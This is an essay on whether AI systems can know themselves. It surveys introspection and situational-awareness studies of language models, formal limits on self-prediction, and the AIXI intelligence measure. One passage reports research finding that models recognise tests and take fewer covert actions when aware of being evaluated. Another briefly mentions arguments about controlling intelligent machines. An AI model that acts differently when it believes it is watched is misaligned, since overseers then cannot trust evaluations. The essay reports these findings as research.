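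*Tell Me About Yourself*, by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), reached a more positive conclusion about dispositions. They trained models on examples that showed a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles or writing insecure code, but never described it. When asked, the trained models could describe the behaviour. One that had learned to choose risky gambles described itself as risk-seeking.

Both results can be right, because training on a single strong trait may make that trait unusually easy to report. The training may also change the model's choices and its self-description together. Risky decisions and talk of loving risk often occur in the same kind of text, so training a model to make risky decisions might also make it more likely to say it loves risk. That description would be true, but it wouldn't come from the model observing its own dispositions.

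Song and colleagues found no evidence that language models can report on their own knowledge of language, an area where they should be strong. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), they asked models which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences. If a model could report on its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match other models' probabilities. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models' answers did not. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) notes that some of the models tested were relatively small, so the result may not apply to the strongest ones.

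Correlations like these can't show whether a model's report depends on its internal state, so in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey altered the state itself using a method called concept injection. He identified the pattern of activity that a concept, such as bread, produces inside a model. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

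Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time at the most favourable settings. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the study and generally did best, but the pattern across models was complicated and depended on how Anthropic trained them after their initial training on text. These results are the clearest sign that introspection might grow with capability, though even the best models were unreliable at it.

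The test may not measure introspection, because adding a pattern for bread makes a model more likely to mention bread whether or not it has noticed anything. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* raises this problem with a related experiment. Lindsey's best evidence is that models sometimes reported an intrusion before writing anything about the concept, so they couldn't have inferred it from their own text.

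Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) examined two kinds of introspection test in *Can LLMs Introspect?* In one, models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own hidden activity. Simple classifiers given only the input text predicted the labels equally well, so success didn't require access to the hidden activity. In the other, researchers altered the hidden activity, and the models couldn't reliably distinguish this tampering from changes to the input. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual.

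A model that detects a disturbance in its internal state without identifying it is still responding to that state, just as a person may correctly feel unwell without knowing why. If the models can do only this, their self-model is very limited and would not let them describe their reasoning or predict what they will do next.

### Knowing about one's situation

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. In *Me, Myself, and AI* (2024), Rudolf Laine and colleagues test this with the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has about 13,000 questions in seven categories. The questions test whether a model knows facts about itself, recognises text it wrote, and can tell whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user. Some questions give an instruction that a model can follow only if it knows which model it is.

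All 16 models did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline on some tasks. Scores on a test of general knowledge only partly predicted the results, so situational awareness was partly distinct from general ability. These models are now more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

Researchers have paid the most attention to whether models recognise tests, because a model that knows it is being tested could behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Another 2025 study, by Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues, looked for a signal in the internal activity of 15 open models that distinguished tests from ordinary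 use. The signal grew stronger with model size, over a range of 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. This shows that the larger models contained the information, but not that they used it.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found stronger evidence that what models represent about their own situation affects what they do. During one experimental training run, the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned that it was probably being tested rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of a test than when they were not.

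The rise might still not reflect greater self-knowledge. Training can make a model more likely to write down something it could already recognise. It also exposes the model to many artificial tasks, from which it could learn to recognise tests without learning anything about itself.

### Holding capability fixed

Any one of three things could make self-knowledge rise with capability. Stronger models may score better on questions about themselves because they score better on questions of every kind. They also tend to be newer, so their training text includes more about language models. And their developers train them to speak as an AI assistant with a certain name, maker and set of abilities.

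The Situational Awareness Dataset provides a partial test of the last explanation. Laine and colleagues compared models trained only on text with versions of the same models that were further trained as assistants. The assistant versions knew more about their situation but did no better on tests of general knowledge. Since both versions had learned from the same original text, neither general knowledge nor text about AI explains the difference. However, developers may have taught the assistants the answers during the further training.

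Training text about AI is a poor explanation for a model's detailed self-knowledge, because nobody has yet written about that model's particular mistakes when the text is collected. The text can supply only what is true of such systems in general, for example that they sometimes invent references. To measure how much it contributes, researchers could remove everything about AI from one copy of a training set, train two models of the same size on the two versions, and compare the models' answers about themselves. They would need to replace the removed text with something equally useful so that both models were equally capable.

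Separating self-knowledge from general ability requires comparing models of equal ability. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 problems. Both solve the same 40, both fail the same 20, and each solves 20 that the other can't. Anyone who can judge difficulty could forecast the results on the 60 problems where the models agree. The test should therefore use the other 40, where general difficulty gives no reason to expect one model to succeed rather than the other. Each model would see the same number of past results from both models, then forecast its own and the other's results on these 40.

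If a model predicted its own behavior better than an equally capable model could, that would be evidence of self-knowledge beyond general ability. Researchers could then repeat the test with stronger pairs of models. If the advantage widened, self-knowledge would be growing with capability.

Existing studies contain parts of this design. Barkan and colleagues offered contracts on which every model had the same success rate, which removes the usual advantage of stronger models. But they drew the tasks from 271 that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They left out the 676 tasks on which the models' results differed, where self-knowledge would matter. Binder and colleagues compared self-prediction with prediction by another model, but the models predicted behaviour rather than success. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context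 Introspection* (2026) suggests future work with a similar comparison, in which a different model would learn to predict the base model's responses.

Training a model to predict its own success, then comparing it with a model given as much training on something else, could show whether better self-knowledge also makes models more capable. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* takes a step towards this by checking whether such training harms the ability the model is learning to assess. No published study seems to have compared equally capable models at several levels of capability, so the claim that stronger models know more about themselves in particular remains largely untested.

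## Why no system can fully predict itself

Better training may give a machine more accurate knowledge of itself, but no training can give it a method that correctly predicts its own behaviour in every circumstance. The proofs of this are easy to overstate, because they still allow a machine to have a complete description of its own program. Having that description is different from being able to predict everything the program will do. For example, a chess program's code describes the program in full, but someone who has read the code still has to work through the game to find out its fortieth move.

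### How a program can contain its own description

Complete self-knowledge may seem impossible because an agent has too little space to store it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent is part of its environment, so to model the environment in every detail, it would also have to model itself in every detail. That self-model would be as big as the whole agent, and so too big to fit inside the agent's head.

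This is a real problem for a machine's complete state at a given moment, which includes everything in its memory. It's not a problem for the machine's program. Consider this instruction to someone with a pen:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out all of it. The quotation doesn't need to contain another quotation, because the writer produces that part by copying. Programmers use the same method to write quines, which are programs that print their own code. A quine stores some text and prints it twice, once as commands and once as stored text. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compares this with the self-reproducing machine that John von Neumann designed on paper in the late 1940s. His machine follows a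 blueprint to build a new machine, then copies the blueprint and attaches the copy. Anything engineers add to such a system has to appear in both the working part and the description, so including the description roughly doubles the system's size but doesn't make it infinite.

The general result is Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem of 1938. Kleene proved that for any computable procedure *f* that turns one program into another, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like *f*(*e*). Suppose *f* turns each program into one that prints the original program's code. Then *f*(*e*) prints the code of *e*, so *e* prints its own code. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), Kleene's proof in essence constructed a self-reproducing program before anyone had built a computer. *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) explains that programmers can therefore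 write a program as if it already had access to its own full text.

A household robot could read its code from a disk, but Kleene's theorem shows that its program could also be written to reproduce that code without reading it from anywhere. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) concludes that any deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete theory of itself. Svozil adds that this is "no entitlement to omniscience". He also warns that obtaining the theory is a separate problem, because no general procedure can work out a system's rules from its behaviour. A robot that had to discover its program by watching itself might never succeed.

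### The diagonal argument

Suppose the robot makes either tea or coffee each morning. It must first announce which one it will make, but it is wired to then make the other. Whatever it announces will be wrong, and if it thinks forever, it makes no prediction. This is true however fast its processor is and however well it understands its own wiring.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after the diagonal of a table with a row for each machine and a column for each input. Reversing every entry on the diagonal gives a new row that differs from each existing row in at least one place, so no machine in the table can produce it.

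The argument needs a step that turns every possible answer into a different one. If the wiring made the robot prepare whatever it announced, all its announcements would be right. A prediction can change the outcome and still be right. Suppose cleaning the kitchen takes the robot twenty minutes plus half the number of minutes it announces, because a longer forecast makes it work more thoroughly. If it announces forty minutes, it will take forty. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, similarly notes that established methods in control engineering refute an earlier claim that a prediction of one's own future can't allow for the effect of learning that prediction.

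The best-known version of the diagonal argument concerns the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. Then a program D could obtain its own code by Kleene's method, run H on that code, and do the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if the prediction is that D will stop and stopping otherwise. H is therefore wrong about D. The recursion theorem that gives a program access to its own code also allows it to do the opposite of any prediction about itself. Noson Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (2003) derives self-reproducing machines and the paradoxes of self-reference from one common scheme.

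This proves that no method can predict every program, but it doesn't prove that any particular robot is unpredictable. A robot without the contrary wiring might correctly predict its choice of drink every morning. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difficult case to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and deliberately build something else.

### The cost of an exact prediction

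Even a robot with ordinary wiring needs time to predict itself. The obvious method is to run an exact copy of its program. If the robot needs ten seconds to choose a route, a full simulation on the same processor will take at least ten seconds, and usually longer because running a simulation adds work. The robot could have chosen the route by the time the simulation finished.

If the robot also consults a simulation of itself whenever it makes a choice, the simulated robot must run a simulation too, and the process never ends. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same loop between two agents that each simulate the other. A time limit breaks the loop. Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a fixed number of steps, but the simulation shows only what happens within those steps.

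Some computations have shortcuts. If a program adds the whole numbers from one to a million one at a time, someone can predict the total, 500,000,500,000, with one multiplication and a division by two. But the diagonal argument rules out a shortcut that works for every program. Suppose a predictor needed only one second to determine what any program would output within ten seconds. A program could be written to run this predictor on its own code, get the answer after about a second, and then output something else before the ten seconds were up, which would make the prediction wrong.

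### What an observer can measure about itself

The storage problem also arises when a machine tries to record its complete present state. Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system's behaviour involves chance.

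A simple classical case shows why. Suppose a robot consists of ten on-off switches and uses three of them to record the state of all ten. The ten switches have 1,024 possible combinations and the three have only eight, so each record must stand for 128 different states on average, however the robot sets the three switches. The argument requires the observer to be only part of the system, to store its results in its own state, and to have the same state in at least two different states of the whole system. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) disputes Breuer's conclusions about quantum measurement, but the switch example doesn't depend on them.

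Breuer's result leaves open which information the robot has to give up. If battery charge matters most, the robot can use its three switches to record which of eight levels the charge is at and ignore everything else.

Measuring something can also disturb it, as when a robot uses a little charge to check its battery. Svozil explains that in classical physics this disturbance could in principle be made as small as you like, but quantum mechanics sets a minimum. For a household robot's battery, that minimum is far too small to matter.

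Engineers could add a second processor to monitor the first. According to *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, a second observer may be able to check what the first can't check about itself, but the second has the same problem. If the monitor is part of the robot, the robot as a whole still has an unmonitored part. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024) uses a general model of physical interactions to prove severe limits on self-observation and self-control, including limits on what a system can gain by adding such a component.

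### Predictions that are guaranteed to be right

Wolpert's theory covers prediction, observation and memory. His "inference device" has a setup, which is how someone configures or programs it, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. The device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. For example, a device could infer tomorrow's weather if one setup made it always answer "Will it rain?" correctly, another did the same for "Will it snow?", and so on for every kind of weather.

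Wolpert proved that no device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup in which it correctly answers the question "Is your answer to this question no?", but both yes and no are wrong. He also proved that for every device there is some yes-or-no fact about the world that it can't infer. Two devices can't infer each other if the way one is set up never limits how the other can be set up, so at most one of them can be guaranteed to predict the other's conclusions correctly.

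Wolpert assumes little more than that the device is part of the universe it answers questions about. His results hold under any physical laws, with any amount of computing power and time, and even if the device's program contains the correct answer. But by his standard, a setup fails if it gives a wrong answer in even one possible history of the universe. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), a later account, makes clear that the theory restricts what an agent can be guaranteed to get right. A robot that is right about itself 99 per cent of the time doesn't contradict these theorems. Wolpert says the limits are unavoidable but often irrelevant, since people seldom need a device that can infer everything.

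### Trusting one's own proofs

Löb's theorem of 1955 limits a different kind of self-knowledge, a reasoner's confidence in its own proofs. Suppose a robot accepts only what it can prove from fixed axioms, which include enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. If the axioms are consistent, the robot can't prove that everything it can prove is true, although such a proof would be useful to it.

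In symbols, with □*P* meaning "*P* is provable", the theorem is

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.

By Löb's theorem, if the robot can prove that a proof of *P* would guarantee *P*, then it can prove *P* itself. If the robot could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove in particular that a proof of "0 = 1" would guarantee that 0 = 1. It could then prove that 0 = 1, so its axioms would be inconsistent.

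This is a problem for a robot that wants to replace its software with an improved version that uses the same axioms, because the robot can't prove that all the new version's conclusions will be true. Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways for an agent to go wrong. If it trusts its future self because it trusts its own reasoning in general, it is inconsistent. If it trusts its future self for no reason, it may put off a task forever because it always expects to do it later. Theorists have partial solutions, but only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough result instead of the best one.

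Löb's theorem can even make self-knowledge harmful. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own code and searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. If it finds a proof that the five pays more, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten.

The agent could try to prove the statement "If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0." If it proved this, it would take the five, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the ten, and in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove that implication. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the statement itself. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the five.

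The error is in how the agent evaluates an option it can prove it won't take. A simpler agent that compares the two bills without reasoning about its own choice takes the ten. At least for this method of making decisions, less self-knowledge leads to better performance.

### Avoiding the contradiction by chance

In the theory of computation, an oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can. An oracle might determine whether any ordinary program will stop, but it would fail for programs that consult it, since they could do the opposite of what it predicts. A stronger oracle could handle those programs but would fail in the same way for programs that consult it. Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle, because they answer at random where a definite answer would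 cause a contradiction.

Suppose the contrary robot asks a reflective oracle whether the chance that the robot will make tea is above 50 per cent. The robot makes coffee if the answer is yes and tea if the answer is no. The oracle must answer correctly when the chance is above or below 50 per cent, but it may answer at random when the chance is exactly 50 per cent. If the oracle always answered yes, the robot would never make tea, so the answer would be wrong. If it answered yes 60 per cent of the time, the robot would make tea 40 per cent of the time, and the oracle would have to answer no every time. The oracle can meet its rules only by answering yes half the time, because the chance of tea is then 50 per cent and random answers are allowed.

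The robot gives up certainty to stay consistent, since it learns the odds of making tea but not which drink it will make today. Demski and Garrabrant point out a more serious limitation, which is that agents that use reflective oracles need unlimited computing power and must know every consequence of their beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to give their self-predicting agents consistent predictions of one another. This part of their theory therefore describes an ideal agent that no one could build.

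### Whether the gap limits intelligence

These results support a qualified version of the premise that complete self-knowledge is impossible. They limit intelligence only if a machine can't become more capable without the self-predictions they rule out, and some tasks, such as planning a morning's housework, don't require those predictions.

A system that is still learning can't fully predict its later choices, though this doesn't stop it from improving. If a robot could already predict the chess move it would choose in every position after another year of practice, it could play those moves now and wouldn't need to practise.

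Even in contests where players try to predict each other, which seem more favourable to the argument, a player may not need to predict itself. A rock-paper-scissors player's choice may depend on what the opponent expects, but a player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability will break even on average against any opponent. That player doesn't need to know its next move in advance, and it's safer if nobody does, because an opponent who knew the move could beat it.

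Work on self-improvement supports the argument better. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can simulate itself, evaluate the result and change its own program accordingly. They find only "quasi-introspection" in current language models, which can monitor themselves to some extent but haven't shown complete access to their own workings. They also cite evidence that models asked to revise their own answers soon stop improving.

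Even if the conjecture is right, it describes a threshold, not an upper limit on intelligence. By Kleene's theorem, a program can have its full code and simulate itself for a limited time, which is all the conjecture requires. The evidence that self-modelling is what current systems lack is also weak. Zhang and colleagues discuss another cause of decline, repeatedly training models on model-generated text, and acknowledge that it would affect even a system with a perfect self-model.

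Löb's theorem could hold back a machine that required proof before every change to itself, since it might reject improvements it couldn't prove safe. But a machine could instead test each change and keep those that work. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical self-improving systems already rely on tests and statistical estimates instead of proofs. The theorem limits what a machine can guarantee more than what it can do. That still matters a great deal to anyone who wants certainty about a self-modifying machine, because tests can miss a serious fault.

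Another system can predict what this one can't. An observer who reads the contrary robot's code can work out that it will announce tea and make coffee, as long as the observer's prediction doesn't affect the robot. Wolpert proved that for any given function, some inference device can infer it, but the proof doesn't show that anyone could build the device. A robot with a new processor ten times as fast could simulate last year's version of itself in a tenth of the time. It still couldn't completely predict its current self, but that wouldn't prevent next year's version from being better.

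A short online post from 2024 conjectures a more practical obstacle. Neural networks often use the same neurons to represent several concepts at once, which researchers call superposition. According to the conjecture, denser superposition makes a network more intelligent but harder for itself to model, because its functions are no longer neatly separated. Errors would then build up quickly when the network modelled itself repeatedly. Among networks of the same size and with the same training, the more intelligent ones would therefore be worse at modelling themselves.

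The post reports no experiment, measurement or proof. Researchers may struggle to disentangle a network's representations, but that doesn't show that the network has the same difficulty, since it uses those representations whenever it computes. Existing evidence is indirect and mixed. When Premakumar and colleagues trained networks to predict their own activity, the networks became simpler. This loosely fits a trade-off, but most of the networks still learned their main task. In Lindsey's tests of introspection, the most capable models generally did best, the opposite of what a simple trade-off would predict.

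The post also suggests that the network could get around the problem by writing out its internal state as text that it can read back, so the post's argument doesn't imply a permanent limit. To test the conjecture, researchers could train networks of equal size with different amounts of superposition, then measure how well each one performs its tasks and predicts its own activity.

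## Whether mathematics defines a most intelligent agent

The proofs about self-prediction don't set a maximum level of intelligence, but the Legg-Hutter measure has one. Legg and Hutter define an agent's score as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

The agent, *π*, is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Each *μ* is an environment, and Σ adds up the terms for every environment that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter cap this total at 1. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. That length depends on the computer running the program, so they measure *K* on one chosen computer, the reference machine.

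Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves the environment's weight. If the shortest program for a coin-guessing game takes 10 bits, the game has a weight of 1/1,024. A game that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weights have to be unequal, since there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because intelligent people favour simple explanations. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

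### Why AIXI comes first

AIXI gets the highest possible score because the expected total reward it maximises is this same sum, with the weights as its initial probabilities for which environment it is in. Legg and Hutter explain that they derived the measure from an earlier ranking, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI, which has no model of its own decisions, therefore ranks first because of how they built the scale.

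*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) allows any non-negative weights in a measure of this type, so two environments are enough to show what the maximum means. Suppose the first environment has a weight of 1/2 and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's first move is left. The second has a weight of 1/4 and gives a reward of 1 if the first move is right. The wrong move gives no reward, and the agent has no information beforehand about which environment it is in.

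An agent that moves left scores 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2. One that moves right scores 1/4, and one that tosses a coin scores 3/8 on average. The best results in the two environments add up to 3/4, but no agent can get both, because it would have to move left and right at once. The maximum is therefore 1/2.

A second move would help. If each environment gave half its reward for the first move and half for the second, the best agent would start with left and switch if it received nothing. It would score 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. No agent, however intelligent, could gain the missing 1/8, because it can't know at the start which environment it is in.

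The agent with the highest score can also do worse than a foolish one in a particular case. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets a note by answering yes, so an intelligent player soon answers yes every time. But the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note, and a player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might survive.

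### Approaching the maximum

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. To be sure it had found the shortest program that gives a certain output, a computer would have to try all the shorter ones and solve the halting problem by determining which of those still running would never stop. Legg and Hutter add that even if *K* were computable, accurately working out all possible futures would be infeasible in practice. For similar reasons, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

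Computable agents can still come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. Their agent looks up AIXI's first actions in a stored table and then does anything. If each reward counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, the rewards after the ninetieth move carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight. An agent with a table for ninety moves would therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI.

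Even if only two observations were possible after each move, that table would need about 10²⁷ entries, and the proof gives no method for filling them in. But it does mean that for every computable agent there is a better computable agent, so the maximum doesn't stop machines at some lower level.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Switching to another reference machine changes the complexity of an environment by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. Leike and Hutter explain that for an agent that only predicts, the switch changes the number of mistakes only by a constant, because the agent corrects a bad initial guess as it sees more evidence. They found no such guarantee for agents that act.

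In the example with two environments, another machine might give the first a weight of 1/4 and the second 1/2. The agent that moves right would then score 1/2 and the one that moves left 1/4, so the left-mover would fall from first place to last without any change in its behaviour.

Leike and Hutter also constructed machines that make AIXI behave badly. Suppose the machine gives a large weight to an environment in which a household robot loses all future reward as soon as it leaves its charging dock. If staying in the dock brings even a modest reward, AIXI will stay there. It will never learn that leaving is safe, because while it stays, the threatening environment looks the same as a harmless one. They proved that a suitable machine can make AIXI follow any computable policy in this way, as long as the policy's expected reward doesn't fall too close to zero. In a task of predicting binary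 digits, AIXI could get only a third of them right, while random guessing would get half.

AIXI built with one reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum on another. On at least one machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another reference machine that prevents AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

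These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that theorists should consider them unnatural. But it is difficult to say what a natural machine would be. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but the ranking he was looking for turned out not to exist. Theorists could instead require a machine to be easy to translate to and from a standard one, but they would then have to choose the standard.

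Meulemans and colleagues note that AIXI can also recover from a bad starting point if it explores more. Leike and Hutter warn that one agent designed to do this must take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The robot would have to leave its dock while believing that this would probably ruin it.

Optimality can also be defined without weights. An agent is what economists call Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal, because for any way of behaving there is an environment that rewards exactly that behaviour. In the two-environment example, both the left-mover and the right-mover are Pareto optimal.

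Mathematics defines a most intelligent agent only after someone has chosen a reference machine, which is why Leike and Hutter call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. A maximum exists whichever machine is chosen. The total reward in any environment is at most 1, and the environments' weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1.

### Perfect chess and the human position

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter asks what this maximum would mean for a society of ever more intelligent machines. He first imagines a world containing only tic-tac-toe, then one containing only chess, which also has a perfect strategy. Players who had mastered that strategy could differ only in speed and in the information they had. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player but probably not a perfect Go player, and he says it is easy to design a game that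 no physical computer could play perfectly.

He then applies the idea to the real world, replacing perfect chess with AIXI's score, and asks how far below that score humans are. If humans are already close, advanced machines would be more intelligent than people but still comprehensible. People could record what the machines did and follow it in slow motion. If humans are far below, machines could become incomprehensible to people long before reaching the maximum.

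Hutter's best argument that humans are close to the upper limit of intelligence is that behaviour once called irrational often turns out to be rational for the person's actual goal. But humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and the difference isn't just speed. He sees no good reason for the series to end with humans, but he leaves the question open.

Leike and Hutter's results suggest that the question has no single answer. If human behaviour is computable, as Hutter assumes, humans score almost the maximum on one reference machine and almost nothing on another. They have a definite score only once someone specifies the machine, and even then nobody could calculate it exactly.

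### A bound on generalisation

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, attributes this dependence to treating an intelligent program as separate from its hardware. What a program does depends on the machine that interprets it, so he thinks a claim about the program alone can't be objective. His theory treats the agent as part of its environment and specifies only which responses are correct in which situations.

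Like Chollet, Bennett identifies intelligence with efficient learning, by which he means generalising correctly from few examples. Suppose a robot has seen its owner wash a red mug and a blue mug in hot water. The rules "wash mugs in hot water" and "wash red or blue mugs in hot water" both fit what it has seen. Bennett would choose the first because it covers more cases. He calls this rule weaker because it is less specific, and argues that the weakest rule that fits the examples is the most likely to stay correct when the task grows.

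A robot can use only rules that its hardware can represent. If its sensors can't tell mugs from bowls, it can't form a rule about mugs. Bennett's upper bound therefore combines a way of representing the task that allows rules to be as weak as possible with the weakest correct rule in that representation. He says no real system can reach this bound, because it can represent only a finite number of distinctions, and too many of them could make its tasks intractable.

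Bennett's proof assumes that every task is equally likely. He argues that any other assumption would mean the environment prefers some goals to others. But tasks involving dirty mugs are more common in a kitchen than most tasks one could define, and a learner that expected them would have an advantage. Weighting tasks equally is still a choice, so the bound seems less objective than he claims. He concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than others have theorised, but he doesn't estimate how far any existing machine is from the bound.

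### Why no computable predictor is best

There is no best predictor among those a computer can run. Legg (2006) proved in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that powerful computable predictors exist but must be highly complex.

The reason is similar to the case of the robot that makes whichever drink it didn't announce. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, a second program can run the predictor and output the opposite digit each time, so that every prediction is wrong. The second program is the first one plus a few instructions, so the sequence it produces is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must therefore be roughly that complex itself.

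Another program, only slightly longer than the predictor that failed, could generate that sequence and so predict it perfectly, but this program would fail on some other sequence. In this respect, there is no best predictor, although better predictors must be more complex.

Legg also found a limit on what theorists can prove. Beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem restricts the analysis of these algorithms. Under the theorem, any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Engineers might therefore build an extremely powerful predictor without anyone being able to prove how powerful it is.

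### Averages, universal procedures and worst cases

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, seem to rule out a most intelligent agent. If all possible problems count equally, every learning method has the same average performance. For example, among the eight possible sequences of three binary digits, each opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another, so any method of predicting the third digit from the first two is right half the time.

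Bruce Edmonds argued in 2006 that these theorems make a universal definition of intelligence impossible. But the Legg-Hutter measure doesn't weight all problems equally. For example, if 111 has twice the weight of 110, a method that sees 11 and predicts another 1 is right two times out of three. The theorems show that no method is better than others unless we assume something about the world. They don't settle whether one method is best in a world with regularities, or limit how well it could do there.

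Undecidability is a different obstacle. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can almost certainly compute anything a physical machine can. If so, no machine can solve the halting problem, however intelligent it is. A machine might still find much faster ways to solve computable problems.

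The halting theorem rules out only a single procedure that correctly decides, for every program, whether it stops. For any one program, either a machine that always answers "it stops" or one that always answers "it never stops" is right, though we may not know which. Successively better machines could also keep settling new cases indefinitely.

Some researchers have applied undecidability to intelligence. In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no general procedure can ensure that people keep control of an intelligent machine, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem. Fox replies that Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to many other properties of programs, doesn't in general apply to traits such as being intelligent or contained. It may therefore be possible to decide whether any given machine has such a trait. Whoever is right, the dispute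 is about recognising intelligence, not how much of it a machine can have.

Computational complexity is the most serious practical limit of the three, because on some problems even enormous increases in computing power bring small gains. Suppose a robot plans delivery routes, and each additional stop doubles the time the best method takes. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more stops in the same time, because doubling ten times multiplies the work by 1,024.

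But most results of this kind concern the hardest possible cases. Real streets may be much easier to plan for than the worst imaginable map, and a route 1 per cent longer than the shortest is usually good enough. Many of these results also depend on unproven conjectures such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed for the worst cases of a standard logic problem grows exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of this hypothesis. If one is correct, at least some problems will be easier than theorists expected.

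### Bounded on one scale, unbounded on another

The Legg-Hutter score can't exceed 1, but on another scale the same agents could have scores with no upper limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, illustrates this with two measures of reliability: the percentage of tasks a system gets right, which can't exceed 100, and the mean time between failures, which has no maximum.

If a robot carries 99 per cent of glasses safely, it drops one in a hundred. At 99.9 per cent it drops one in a thousand, and at 99.99 per cent one in ten thousand. At 100 per cent the average number of glasses carried per drop is infinite, even though the robot has merely stopped dropping glasses. Ord compares this to an infinity that appeared in the equations for a black hole's edge in 1916. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates rather than from the black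 hole itself.

Hutter had made a similar point about chess. If *I* is a player's intelligence on a scale where perfect play is 1, the formula 1/(1 − *I*) converts it to a scale with no upper limit, where 0.9 becomes 10 and 0.99 becomes 100. The same formula converts a robot's success rate into glasses per drop. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible for intelligence, because an increase of 0.001 seems like a tiny improvement anywhere on it.

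Some changes of scale, such as taking logarithms, neither add nor remove a ceiling. Ord notes that if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Exponential growth, for example, becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the line still rises without limit.

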